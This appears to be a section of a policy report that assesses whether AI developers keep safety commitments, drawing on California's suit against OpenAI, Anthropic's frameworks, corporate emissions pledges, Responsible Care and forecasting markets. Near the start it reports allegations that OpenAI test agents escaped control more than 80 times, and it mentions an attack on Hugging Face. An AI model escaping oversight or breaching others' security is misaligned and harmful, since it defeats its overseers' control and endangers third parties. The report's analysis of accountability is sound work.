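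California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. It alleges that OpenAI actually ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and failed to follow its own internal policies. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

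OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit seemed to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He also said OpenAI had been open about the attack and had strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the suit's claims, so a grader shouldn't yet count what it alleges as broken promises.

The size of the penalties Bonta seeks depends on how the court counts violations. He asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, which a company with a $40 billion run rate earns in about two seconds. If the court found that OpenAI had misled a million users and treated each as a violation, the penalty would be $2.5 billion. Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta also wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. These remedies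 probably explain much of the appeal of the older laws.

If Bonta wins on his claim about misleading statements, a developer could also be liable for safety assurances that it never filed under SB 53. Voluntary commitments would then carry some legal risk, at least when a company presents them to customers as descriptions of what it does. That risk would give companies a reason to keep such commitments, but also to describe their safeguards vaguely.

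The suit also shows how slowly the law can work. California filed it four months after the attack, and Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. If Bonta struggles to establish what happened after a public attack, he will find it even harder to discover that a developer skipped a test when doing so caused no visible harm.

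Other plaintiffs have sued since September, but their cases provide even less evidence about adherence. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes coordinated suits that eight state attorneys general filed against OpenAI in October over harm to ChatGPT's users, including children. On 12 November, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's Unfair Competition Law, seeking to halt the development of more advanced models (LAist, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). They argue that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent harm (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). Private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property to sue under this law, which may be difficult for groups worried mainly about future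 catastrophes.

### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 and already had a detailed safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy. Just before the law took effect, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with the law instead of using that policy. Gallagher describes the new framework as significantly thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. The Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary.

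Less than two months later, Anthropic removed its promise to pause from the voluntary policy. Having two documents probably made little difference to that decision. If Anthropic had filed the fuller policy under SB 53, it could still have deleted the promise as long as it published a reason within 30 days, and it published its reasons even without that requirement.

The arrangement matters more for the promises that remain, such as the yearly outside review of whether Anthropic followed its procedures. If that promise was only in the voluntary policy and Anthropic skipped the review, California probably couldn't fine the company for failing to follow its legal framework. Anthropic might still be liable if it falsely claimed that the review took place.

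Gallagher sees the thinner document as an attempt to minimise what the law could hold Anthropic to, and expects other companies to follow. A more charitable explanation is that a company risking a fine for every missed goal has good reason to keep experimental or ambitious goals out of its legal document. A second document lets it keep publishing goals it might otherwise have deleted.

A grader can't tell from the documents alone which motive was stronger, but Gallagher's explanation becomes more likely if the voluntary policy keeps shrinking towards the legal one. The loss of the pause promise fits that pattern, but the argument about competitors explains it just as well.

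### Higher adherence to smaller promises

Legal requirements have had mixed effects on what companies promise. OpenAI's legal document covers the same four risks as the EU's Code of Practice, including loss of control and harmful manipulation, so regulation probably led OpenAI to promise more on paper than it otherwise would have. Anthropic's legal document contains less than its voluntary one. Neither case shows that legal force makes companies more likely to keep their commitments. OpenAI is accused of ignoring its broader promise, and Anthropic's legal document promises so little that keeping it would be weak evidence that the law had worked.

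Framework A from the earlier example would remove 80% of some risk if followed, or 32% in expectation at a 40% chance of adherence. If making A legally binding raised that chance to 60%, the expected reduction would be 48%. But if the developer instead filed a weaker framework that would remove 20% of the risk and had a 95% chance of being followed, the expected reduction would be only 19%, less than the original 32%.

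If the developer also keeps A as a voluntary policy, the public may be no worse off than before the law. If it lets A lapse, the expected reduction falls from 32% to 19%. Adherence would still rise from 40% to 95%, so someone who tracked only adherence would consider the law a great success.

### The case for letting companies write the rules

Supporters of SB 53 have a serious argument for letting companies choose their own rules, even if some choose weak ones. AI may be changing too quickly for legislators to define the best standards, a view for which Gallagher cites Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later joined OpenAI. A detailed rule written in 2023 might have required developers to keep running tests that no longer distinguish safe models from dangerous ones.

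*Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, argues that governments may lock in bad rules if they act too early but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 lets companies design their own practices but requires them to disclose evidence that legislators can use to write better laws later. The report presents the law as a first step and recommends that California strengthen the system for evaluating models and make sure the state learns enough about serious incidents.

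The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* adds that developers and researchers haven't yet agreed on standards for dangerous behaviour, so disclosure leaves room to experiment. Brookings says yearly framework updates and quarterly summaries make oversight continuous. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, SB 53 also requires the state's technology department to recommend each year, from 2027, whether to update some of the law's definitions.

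These are good arguments against writing technical thresholds into a statute, but weaker ones against other requirements, such as outside verification or a waiting period before a developer can weaken its framework. Legislators can require 90 days' notice before a company abandons the biological test it chose, even if they don't know which test is best. Gallagher points to financial accounting as a model, in which an expert private body writes the standards and a government regulator oversees that body.

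A law that made every close competitor wait under the same conditions could also prevent most of the largest cost of keeping a promise, which is losing customers to a rival. In the earlier example, that loss made up as much as $5.4 billion of the $6.7 billion cost of waiting. SB 53 can't prevent it, because a strict rule binds only the developer that writes it.

OpenAI has asked California for something closer to a common rule. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reported that in August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI proposed that SB 53 should require monitoring of models during training and evaluation for attempts to get past other organisations' security. OpenAI was already strengthening its own monitoring, so the proposal is only weak evidence that it would accept a burdensome new duty. It is better evidence that developers object less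 to such duties when their rivals have them too.

State laws can disappear too. Gallagher notes that in March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws but proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks. A grader forecasting adherence several years ahead should allow for the chance that the legal duty will no longer exist.

### How much credit to give legal force

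A grader should first check which document contains the commitment. A promise in a voluntary policy shouldn't get credit for legal force just because the developer has filed a different framework under SB 53. If the promise is in the filed framework and is easy to keep and to check, the grader should raise the estimate modestly. The dispute over OpenAI's tiers is a reason to keep that increase small until California fines a developer for breaking its framework.

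For a promise to pause, it matters most whether the developer can change the text by itself. In the earlier example, such a promise had a 40% chance of surviving until its trigger arrived and a 50% chance of then being obeyed, or 20% overall. If fines raised the chance of obedience to 60% but the developer could still rewrite the promise, the overall chance would rise to only 24%. If the developer needed a court's or regulator's consent to change the promise, and its chance of survival rose to 90%, the overall chance would be 45% even if obedience stayed at 50%.

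SB 53 provides no such protection. The terms OpenAI agreed to with two state attorneys general in 2025 come closer, and a court order in Bonta's case would too. A grader should give much more credit to a commitment in such an order or agreement than to the same words in a framework the company can edit.

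## What has predicted whether voluntary pledges are kept in other fields?

Too few AI commitments have come due to measure what predicts whether developers keep them. Companies in other industries have made many more voluntary pledges, and researchers have followed some past their deadlines. Pledges to cut pollution are particularly useful to study because companies report their pollution in numbers that outsiders can compare with what they promised.

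### Emissions targets for 2020

*Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) followed 1,041 companies that had promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. The companies reported their targets and progress each year to CDP, which runs the largest collection of corporate climate data. The study included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of a company's direct emissions or of the emissions from the energy it bought. The average target was a cut of about 24%.

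They counted a target as met if the company reported meeting it, and as missed if the company still reported on it in 2021 but had fallen short. They counted a target as disappeared if the company stopped mentioning it before 2021 without having met it.

| Outcome | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Met | 633 | 60.8% |
| Missed | 88 | 8.5% |
| Disappeared | 320 | 30.7% |

Finnair's target was one that disappeared. *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (Columbia News Service, 2025) reports that the airline's financial statements did not mention the target when 2020 arrived. Finnair had instead set new targets for 2025 and 2045.

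Some companies replaced their disappeared target with a more ambitious one, so a disappearance isn't always a failure. For companies that had promised to cut their total emissions, Jiang and colleagues could compare the abandoned target with actual 2020 emissions, and 63.2% would have missed it. If that share held for all 320 companies, about 202 of them missed their target without reporting it, more than twice as many as the 88 that reported a miss.

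The success rate therefore depends on how a grader treats the missing targets. It is 88% if they are left out, 61% if they all count as failures, and about 72% if those that companies would have met count as successes. Only 15% of the disappearances happened in 2020, so the pandemic can't explain most of them. Companies usually dropped the target before it was due, much as AI developers weakened their promises to pause.

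Even 61% may be too high for a typical company. The results are self-reported, although the companies that admitted missing their targets had cut emissions less. Companies with 2020 targets also started with better environmental records than others that reported to CDP. Lower economic activity during the pandemic may have helped some of them meet their targets at the end.

### Which companies missed their targets?

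The percentages in this table come from the counts that Jiang and colleagues published. The rest of each group missed their targets openly.

| Group | Met | Disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| Low-emission industries | 70% | 25% |
| High-emission industries | 56% | 34% |
| Countries without mandatory environmental disclosure | 71% | 22% |
| Countries with mandatory environmental disclosure | 57% | 34% |
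| Companies with less media coverage of their emissions | 58% | 32% |
| Companies with more media coverage of their emissions | 64% | 30% |

The difference between industries suggests that cost matters, because cutting emissions is probably harder for a steelmaker than for a bank. Energy companies were especially likely to stop mentioning their targets. Only two of them openly missed a target, but about 39% of their targets disappeared.

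More ambitious targets, however, were not more likely to fail. Companies may have chosen targets they already knew they could afford, with the ambitious ones coming from companies that could cut emissions cheaply. An AI developer that promises to pause until a safeguard works often doesn't know whether it can afford the pause, so a grader shouldn't be much reassured by this result.

Slow progress was the most useful sign that a company would miss or drop its target. Companies that did so were significantly more likely to have been behind schedule in earlier years, where the schedule assumed equal progress each year from the starting year to 2020. Outsiders could see this long before the deadline. The nearest equivalent for an AI developer would be whether it has started building the safeguards its next threshold requires.

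The result for disclosure laws is surprising, and countries that put a price on carbon showed the same pattern. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under more pressure to hit a target may prefer dropping it to missing it, and that companies in less regulated countries may report success less accurately. These are simple comparisons between groups that differ in many other ways, so they don't show that disclosure laws cause companies to abandon promises. But they are a reason not to assume that a transparency law will make companies keep promises they remain free to withdraw.

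### Did anyone notice?

Jiang and colleagues found press coverage of three of the 88 missed targets and none of the targets that disappeared. All three companies had already admitted the miss in their sustainability reports. Of the 78 reports the researchers found for companies that missed a target, 26 acknowledged the miss, and only 16 of those did so plainly.

On average, share prices, environmental ratings, media sentiment and the number of environmental shareholder proposals did not change significantly when companies missed their targets. Kraft Heinz and FedEx may be exceptions. Their shares fell by 5.8% and 4.2% relative to expectations around the time of the news coverage, but other events could explain two cases. If the coverage did cause the falls, investors punished companies that admitted missing their targets but not those that kept quiet.

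Announcing a target improved a company's media coverage and environmental ratings, so a company could get most of the benefit up front and face almost no penalty if it missed the target. Companies that were later to set their first targets tended to have worse environmental performance, as one would expect if they had noticed that announcing a target helped them even if they missed it.

The invented example in the argument for precise triggers assumed that outsiders would recognise 90% of breaches of a precise promise. Every target in this study had a number and a date, but journalists covered only about 3% of the misses. A precise promise makes a breach easy to recognise only for someone who goes back and checks.

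### Responsible Care, a programme without penalties

The American chemical industry started Responsible Care in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Every member of the industry's main trade association had to adopt it. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own goals. For example, companies had to reduce waste continually, but the code set no minimum reduction.

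Enforcement was weak. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the result, signed by its chief executive, to the association. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme worked anyway. They used official reports of toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities, owned by about 1,500 companies, between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then estimated how much a facility of a given size in a given part of the industry would normally emit. A facility that emitted more than this counted as dirty for its type. This let them compare members with non-members without penalising plants for being large.

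The companies that joined polluted more for their type than those that didn't. They were also larger and better known, and tended to work in the more polluting parts of the industry. King and Lenox argue that a company with a poor record could use membership as a kind of insurance, pointing to it after an accident.

Members then improved no faster than other companies. In the simplest comparison, they improved more slowly. When King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, members still improved more slowly, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. After 1990, non-members increased their yearly rate of emissions cuts by about 11 percentage points, and members by only about 2. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, so someone looking only at members' falling emissions could have credited the programme with an industry-wide trend.

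These results call for some caution. Members may have reported their emissions more fully than non-members, which would make them look dirtier. The simple comparison also explained less than 7% of the variation in how much companies improved. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's draft of *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* adds that companies may have joined because they were struggling to cut pollution and wanted help, which would make the programme look worse than it was. The comparison over time avoids this problem but depends on the few companies that joined or left during the period.

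Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to get around this by using pressure on a company's other plants. If local regulators push Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, Dow may be more likely to join Responsible Care, but that pressure shouldn't directly change pollution at its plant in Louisiana. They could then check whether pollution fell in Louisiana. They still found no sign that membership reduced pollution on average.

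Membership may also have protected companies from the effects of each other's accidents. When one chemical company had an accident, others in the industry suffered too, but Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that this harm fell after the programme began. Commitments can apparently protect an industry's reputation without making its members much cleaner, so a grader shouldn't treat public approval of a commitment as evidence that it is being kept.

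### What happened after outside checks began

Responsible Care made third-party certification mandatory from 2005, which created a rare test of external verification. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared emissions from members' and non-members' plants before and after the change. It used data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no detectable effect on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) studied 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on how often accidents happened or how serious they were.

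A result like this doesn't rule out a small benefit, especially for accidents, which are rare. Certification might also have done little here for at least two reasons, and would do more where they don't apply. First, the original codes governed how companies managed pollution but set no limits on it, so if the later standards were similar, a plant could pass and still pollute heavily. Second, as the law tightened, the share of the programme that went beyond legal requirements fell from 87% in its early days to 25% by 2002, according to Quality Digest, which left certifiers with little extra to enforce.

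The wider evidence on Responsible Care is mixed. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) covered 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001, before certification. In the conference paper *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, Li and colleagues list it among the studies in which self-regulation improved members' performance. The programme may therefore have made plants safer without making them cleaner. This would fit the view that companies keep the promises that serve their own interests, since accidents are costly to the company that has them.

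King and Lenox contrast the chemical industry with American nuclear power, where self-regulation is widely thought to have worked better. The nuclear industry's own Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspected its members and twice passed its findings to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Nuclear power also had fewer companies and much less competition.

King concluded in a later article for the Tuck School of Business, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective programmes have both impartial checks and some outside power to discipline members. It would help explain the certification results if checks work only when members can be disciplined. Burnat and Davidson's model of audits also implies that checks depend on discipline.

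### Ratings of national climate pledges

Some researchers have rated governments' climate promises using signs much like the six for AI developers. Rogelj, Fransen and colleagues, in *Credibility gap in net-zero climate targets leaves world at high risk* (2023), asked three questions about each country's target for reaching net-zero emissions:

- Is it legally binding?
- Is there a credible plan for carrying it out?
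- Will current policies already reduce emissions over the next decade?

CarbonCopy's *World at high risk due to the credibility gap* reports that only 12 of 35 targets were legally binding. About 90% of the targets received a confidence rating of "lower" or "much lower". The European Union got three favourable answers and a "higher" rating.

The ratings make a large difference to the forecast. Rogelj and colleagues estimate that warming would peak at about 1.7°C if governments kept all their climate promises. If they kept only the higher-confidence net-zero targets, on top of current policies, warming would reach about 2.4°C by 2100, close to the 2.6°C expected from current policies alone.

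For *Determining the credibility of commitments in international climate policy*, Victor, Lumkowsky and Dannenberg (2022) asked more than 800 experts who had taken part in climate negotiations and debates to rate how ambitious countries' pledges were and how likely governments were to keep them (UC San Diego, *Will Paris Succeed?*). The countries with the boldest pledges also received the highest credibility ratings. The quality of a country's political institutions explained more of the variation in these ratings than any other factor, while the costs and benefits of cutting emissions explained almost none.

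Neither team checked its ratings against results, and nobody else appears to have done so since. It would have been too early, because the national pledges mostly run to 2030 and the net-zero targets to around mid-century. Rogelj and colleagues chose their three questions because they seemed sensible, as Alaga and colleagues did with the criteria in the GovAI rubric. The evidence on corporate targets gives some indirect support to the question about current policies, because companies that were behind schedule did worse.

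Victor and colleagues measured what experts believed, and those beliefs can go out of date. One of the researchers told Inside Climate News for *Is the Paris Agreement Working?* that the United States got one of the lowest credibility ratings, but that the experts answered by 2020 and were judging a pledge from 2016. Experts also gave poor countries high ratings, possibly because they expected rich countries to pay, according to a commentary summarised by Tsinghua University. A government can also keep a pledge by luck. UC San Diego attributes China's progress partly to its economic downturn, and progress made for that reason would not show whether China is willing to make sacrifices.

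### How the findings bear on the six signs

| Sign | Evidence from other fields | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of compliance | Companies in high-emission industries met fewer targets, but ambitious targets failed no more often (Jiang and colleagues). Cost didn't explain experts' ratings of countries (Victor and colleagues). | Weak support |
| Specificity of triggers | Almost a third of numerical, dated targets disappeared, and the press rarely noticed a miss (Jiang and colleagues). There were no vague targets for comparison. | Silent on adherence; weakens the claim that outsiders notice breaches of precise promises |
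| Independence of governance | Experts trusted countries with better political institutions (Victor and colleagues). None of the studies compared company boards. | Silent |
| Past record | Companies behind schedule were more likely to miss or drop the target (Jiang and colleagues). | Supports tracking progress on the same promise; silent on earlier promises |
| External verification | Certification had no detectable effect on emissions (Vidovic and colleagues) or accidents (Li and colleagues). Companies with more media coverage met slightly more targets. | Weakens it, at least for checks with no strong penalty |
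| Legal force | A programme without sanctions didn't speed up improvement (King and Lenox). Companies in countries with disclosure laws met fewer targets. | Supports real penalties, mainly through the nuclear comparison; weakens disclosure duties alone |

Rogelj and colleagues treat legal force as a reason for confidence that a pledge will be kept, but they didn't test that assumption, so their ratings aren't evidence for it.

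The signs these studies measured had modest effects. Companies in low-emission and high-emission industries differed by about 13 percentage points in their chance of meeting a target. A grader who moves an estimate for an AI developer by 30 or 40 points because of one sign is assuming a much larger effect than researchers have found with a thousand companies.

### How far AI developers resemble these companies

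Studies with large samples can detect patterns that wouldn't show up among a handful of AI developers. To have a good chance of detecting a 13-point difference, researchers would need roughly 200 promises in each group. Only a few companies are building the most capable models, so one chief executive's decision can change the industry's average. Members of a small group can, however, watch each other closely. That seems to have helped in nuclear power, but the nuclear companies had little reason to race each other and a regulator that could shut them down.

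AI also changes much faster. An emissions target usually lasts for years, and a company can adjust along the way. A new model can reach a dangerous capability within months, perhaps before anyone has built the safeguard, and some triggers may never occur. Developers also revise their frameworks often, which gives them more chances to drop a promise. The 31% disappearance rate for emissions targets therefore probably underestimates how often long-lasting AI commitments that are expensive to keep will disappear.

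Outsiders would notice breaches of some kinds of promises more easily than others. American law made chemical plants report their toxic emissions, and King and Lenox warn that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries. There is no comparable public record of AI developers' tests and security measures. But journalists and watchdogs follow the leading developers' published frameworks far more closely than anyone followed most of those 1,041 emissions targets, so a large developer would find it hard to delete a promise to pause unnoticed.

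AI probably differs most from other fields in the reward for breaking a promise. A chemical company that neglects its pollution controls saves money but doesn't usually take over the market as a result. An AI developer that releases a model while its rivals wait could take many of their customers. For promises that are easy to keep, such as publishing a report, the 61% success rate is a reasonable comparison, and it is close to the share of Seoul signatories that published a framework. For a promise to give up months of sales, a grader should start with an estimate well below 61%.

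## Were the broken commitments foreseen, and how could the signs be tested?

Many people now say Anthropic was never going to keep its promise to pause. Only a few wrote something like this before February 2026, and fewer gave a probability. A written forecast is much better evidence of foresight because nobody can adjust it to fit what happened.

### Forecasts made beforehand

Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht made the clearest written prediction in July 2024, 19 months before version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. Gallagher quotes their claim that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". Their argument was entirely about cost. Training a leading model takes billions of dollars, and the investors and computing suppliers who provide the money want a return. Even a company that starts out caring about safety has to satisfy these funders to stay at the frontier.

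Hermle and Leicht were right about pledges to pause, which four large developers weakened or dropped. Their prediction was less accurate for Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards, which are mostly still in place even though they were also inconvenient. They gave no probability or deadline, so their prediction could never have turned out false.

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) also predicted that voluntary commitments would be insufficient to contain the risks from AI, but that prediction did not address whether companies would keep them.

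The best-documented disagreement began in autumn 2023 on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers debate. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, argued that the company had already committed to pause under certain circumstances. He conceded that the company could always meet its security conditions with enough time and effort, but he thought there was a reasonable chance that the conditions would force a pause. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, thought Hubinger's description of the commitment was barely true.

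Habryka then set up a small market on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on forecasts. Traders bet on whether the security commitments in Anthropic's 2023 policy would delay its development of more powerful models by a month or more. They put the chance at 21% in February 2025, 11% that October and near zero by April 2026, after Anthropic had rewritten the policy. One commenter had worried that Anthropic might pause for a month or two, make a token improvement and carry on, and gave only about a 5% chance of a pause long enough to solve the problem.

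Another commenter asked what would happen if Anthropic dropped the commitments. Habryka answered that the market would resolve "no" unless Anthropic replaced them with ones that were roughly as strict or stricter. So at least one person had thought of the way the promise eventually failed.

But the market didn't measure whether Anthropic would keep its word, because a company that has its safeguards ready on time doesn't need to pause. Traders could have reached 11% by assuming a 20% chance that the safeguards would be late and a 55% chance that Anthropic would then pause. They could also have reached it by assuming an 11% chance that the safeguards would be late and being certain that Anthropic would then pause.

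Forecasters on another site, Metaculus, considered the broader question of whether OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic would announce before 2026 that it was pausing its largest training runs for safety reasons. A pause of any length would have counted. The table shows their estimates alongside several from Manifold.

| Question | Date of estimate | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2023 security commitments cause a one-month pause (Manifold) | February 2025 | 21% | "No" under Habryka's rule |
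| The same | October 2025 | 11% | The same |
| One of three developers announces a pause in large training runs before 2026 (Metaculus) | January 2025 | 4% | Apparently no |
| The same | June 2025 | 2.5% | The same |
| A copy of that question on Manifold | May 2025 | 12% | The same |
| OpenAI voluntarily pauses capabilities research before 2027 (Manifold) | February 2025 | 16% | Debatable |
| Anthropic announces an ASL-3 system in 2025 (Manifold) | April 2025 | 72% | Debatable |

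The forecasters who expected no pause by the end of 2025 seem to have been right. But OpenAI suspended much of its most advanced training in September 2026, so the assumption that leading developers never stop would have been wrong within a year. The suspension lasted 11 days and covered one kind of training, so judges could disagree about whether it counts as pausing "capabilities research".

The ASL-3 question had a similar problem because it required Anthropic to state "without hedging" that a system was ASL-3. Traders put the chance of this at 72%. A month later, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards, but only as a precaution. Traders had roughly foreseen what Anthropic would do, but not how it would word the announcement.

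None of these questions was directly about whether a developer would keep a promise when it came due. The answers are evidence that forecasters doubted there would be a pause, but only weak evidence of what they thought about the companies' honesty.

### Who expected the promises to hold?

Confident written forecasts that the commitments would hold are hard to find. Habryka recalled in 2026 that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. If they did, many insiders were wrong, but this is one critic's memory of private conversations. Supporters were more careful in public. The essay *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* claimed only that policies like Anthropic's made a pause more likely if safeguards weren't ready in time. It also said these policies weren't a substitute for regulation.

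Claims of foresight made after the event deserve little weight. Williams and Freund wrote in 2026 that they had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. Habryka called the old policy "obviously unworkable" in a comment quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Habryka did have doubts early on, as his 2023 argument with Hubinger shows. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI companies, asked for credit for having called the policy empty. A LessWrong user searched for a written prediction and found none. Habryka replied that Yudkowsky had made such predictions aloud at a 2024 conference, in front of about 30 people.

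These people may all be telling the truth, but a grader can't see what else they predicted, how confident they were, or how many others expected the opposite and have kept quiet since. Mowshowitz has at least put his next prediction on record. He doubts that Anthropic will hold back when doing so is expensive, and has promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if it makes a long and costly pause.

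### From a sign to a probability

Suppose a grader has records of 20 promises, of which developers kept ten and broke ten. (The numbers in this example are invented.) Eight of the kept promises and three of the broken ones had a particular sign, such as a named outside reviewer.

If developers keep half of 100 new promises like these, the sign should appear on 40 of the 50 they keep and 15 of the 50 they break. They would then keep 40 of the 55 promises with the sign (73%) and 10 of the 45 without it (22%).

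The starting rate matters as much as the sign. The same sign raises the estimate to 40% if developers usually keep only 20% of promises of this type, and to 80% if they usually keep 60%.

The grader then notices that the promise also has a precise trigger, which is just as common as a reviewer among kept promises and just as rare among broken ones. The two signs usually appear together, because reviewers mostly agree to check promises that are precise enough to check. Suppose that, among promises with a reviewer, 90% of those kept and 80% of those broken also have a precise trigger. The trigger should then raise the estimate only from 73% to 75%. Treating it as independent evidence would raise the estimate to 88%.

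This invented sign is also very strong. The gap between 73% and 22% is about four times the gap between low-emission and high-emission industries in the study of corporate climate targets.

### Scoring the forecast

One common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the result, where the result is 1 for a kept promise and 0 for a broken one. Lower scores are better.

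| Forecast | Score if the developer keeps the promise | Score if it breaks the promise | Average if developers keep 73% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 73% | 0.07 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| 88% | 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.22 |

The grader who counted the same evidence twice looks best whenever a developer keeps its promise, but does worse than the 73% forecaster over many promises. One or two results aren't enough to tell which of them is better.

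Six results are also weak evidence of a grader's skill. If a grader gets five out of six right, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well 11% of the time, and someone who always predicted "kept" would do so 23% of the time if developers keep 60% of their promises. A researcher would need about 35 separate promises to have a good chance of distinguishing a grader who is right 73% of the time from a coin toss.

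The cases would have to be independent of one another. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all retreated from pausing, but they compete with one another and each could see what the others had done. Because the four retreats happened under the same pressure, they provide less evidence than four independent cases would.

### How the test could go wrong

The most serious problem is that a sign can look powerful just because it tends to come with easy promises, which developers keep more often than hard ones. Suppose developers keep 90% of 50 easy promises and 20% of 50 hard ones. Outside reviewers check 40 of the easy promises and ten of the hard ones, and their checks have no effect. Developers would still keep 76% of the reviewed promises and 34% of the others. To avoid this error, a grader should compare reviewed and unreviewed promises of about the same difficulty, and judge the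 difficulty before seeing the results.

Promises that never come due can also make a developer's record look better than it is. If a developer makes ten conditional promises, seven never come due and it keeps one of the other three, it can truthfully claim to have broken only 20% of its promises, even though it kept only 33% of those that came due.

Trying many signs can also mislead a grader. A useless sign would still produce a split as favourable as eight and three about 3% of the time. A grader who tried six unrelated, useless signs would have a 19% chance of finding at least one that looked this good. Choosing the signs before collecting the outcomes, then testing them on new promises, mostly solves this.

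Developers may also change what they promise in response to grading. If graders reward companies for naming an outside reviewer, companies that intend to break their promises can name one too. Suppose reviewers come to be named in nine of every ten promises that developers will keep and seven of every ten that they will break. A grader who starts with a 50% estimate that a developer will keep its promise would then raise it to only 56% on seeing a named reviewer. A grader still using last year's figures would raise it to 73%.

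Finally, a developer can change a promise before anyone checks whether it was kept. Anthropic promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 before reaching ASL-3, but that promise was no longer in its policy when it released a model under ASL-3 in May 2025. In Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to a revision from October 2024. Anthropic later added that it had defined capability thresholds for ASL-4, but the original promise had also included tests to warn that a model was getting close. The main version history didn't mention the removal, although a marked-up PDF linked from the same page did. A forecast that Anthropic would keep its 2023 promise would have been wrong, but a forecast about "Anthropic's current policy" couldn't have tested this because the policy no longer contained the promise.

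### A small test with real goals

Anthropic's roadmap of safety goals is a rare set of promises with dates, and for some the company states how confident it is of meeting them. Anthropic doesn't treat these goals as hard commitments, but its *Previous goals* (2026) preserves the old wording and dates, so outsiders can score them.

| Goal | Due | Anthropic's confidence | Result, by its own account |
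|---|---|---|---|
| Internal report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | High | Done on 29 March |
| Start ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | High | Done by 2 April |
| Publish policy proposals | 1 July 2026 | Not stated | Done by 8 July |
| List what extreme security would require | 15 May 2026, later 30 September | Not stated | "Broadly achieved" |
| Prototype for verifying which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Not stated | Achieved |
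| Find jailbreaks at least as well as outside bounty hunters | 1 January 2027 | Moderate | Done on 6 October 2026 |
| Check training and behaviour against Claude's constitution | 1 October 2026 | Moderate to high | Partly done, then retired on 19 October |

A lenient grader would give Anthropic six out of seven, or 86%. A stricter one would also count the postponed goal as a failure, for a score of five out of seven, or 71%. Even the stricter score allows for a delay of a few days on two deadlines.

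The retired goal concerned the document that describes how Anthropic wants its model, Claude, to behave. Anthropic ran the promised check on a sample of its training data, found nothing that its existing reviews weren't already catching, and stopped running it routinely. That is a sensible reason to stop, but Anthropic also admitted that it had tested its arguments about Claude's alignment less extensively than it intended, and it retired the goal 18 days after the deadline.

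Anthropic met both goals in which it had high confidence, and one of the two in which its confidence was at least partly moderate. Many badly calibrated companies would produce the same record as a well-calibrated one, and Anthropic judged the results itself. The record is most useful for forecasting whether Anthropic will meet its next routine goal.

### Forecasts to register for 2027

Graders could start a better test now. The dates in this table come from Anthropic's roadmap (2026), its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's 2023 promise of computing power.

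| Due | Promise | Difficulty for an outside grader |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | Anthropic will have a system that investigates misuse with little or no human help | Only Anthropic can see how well it works |
| 1 January 2027 | Anthropic will keep central records of its critical AI development and use AI to look for threats in them | The goal is to move "toward" full coverage |
| 15 January 2027 | Anthropic will publish a proposal on controlling the pace of AI development, or explain why it hasn't | It can fail only by publishing neither |
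| About February 2027 | Anthropic will publish its next Risk Report | Easy to check |
| About February 2027 | An outside party will have reviewed whether Anthropic followed its own procedures | Anthropic need not publish the review |
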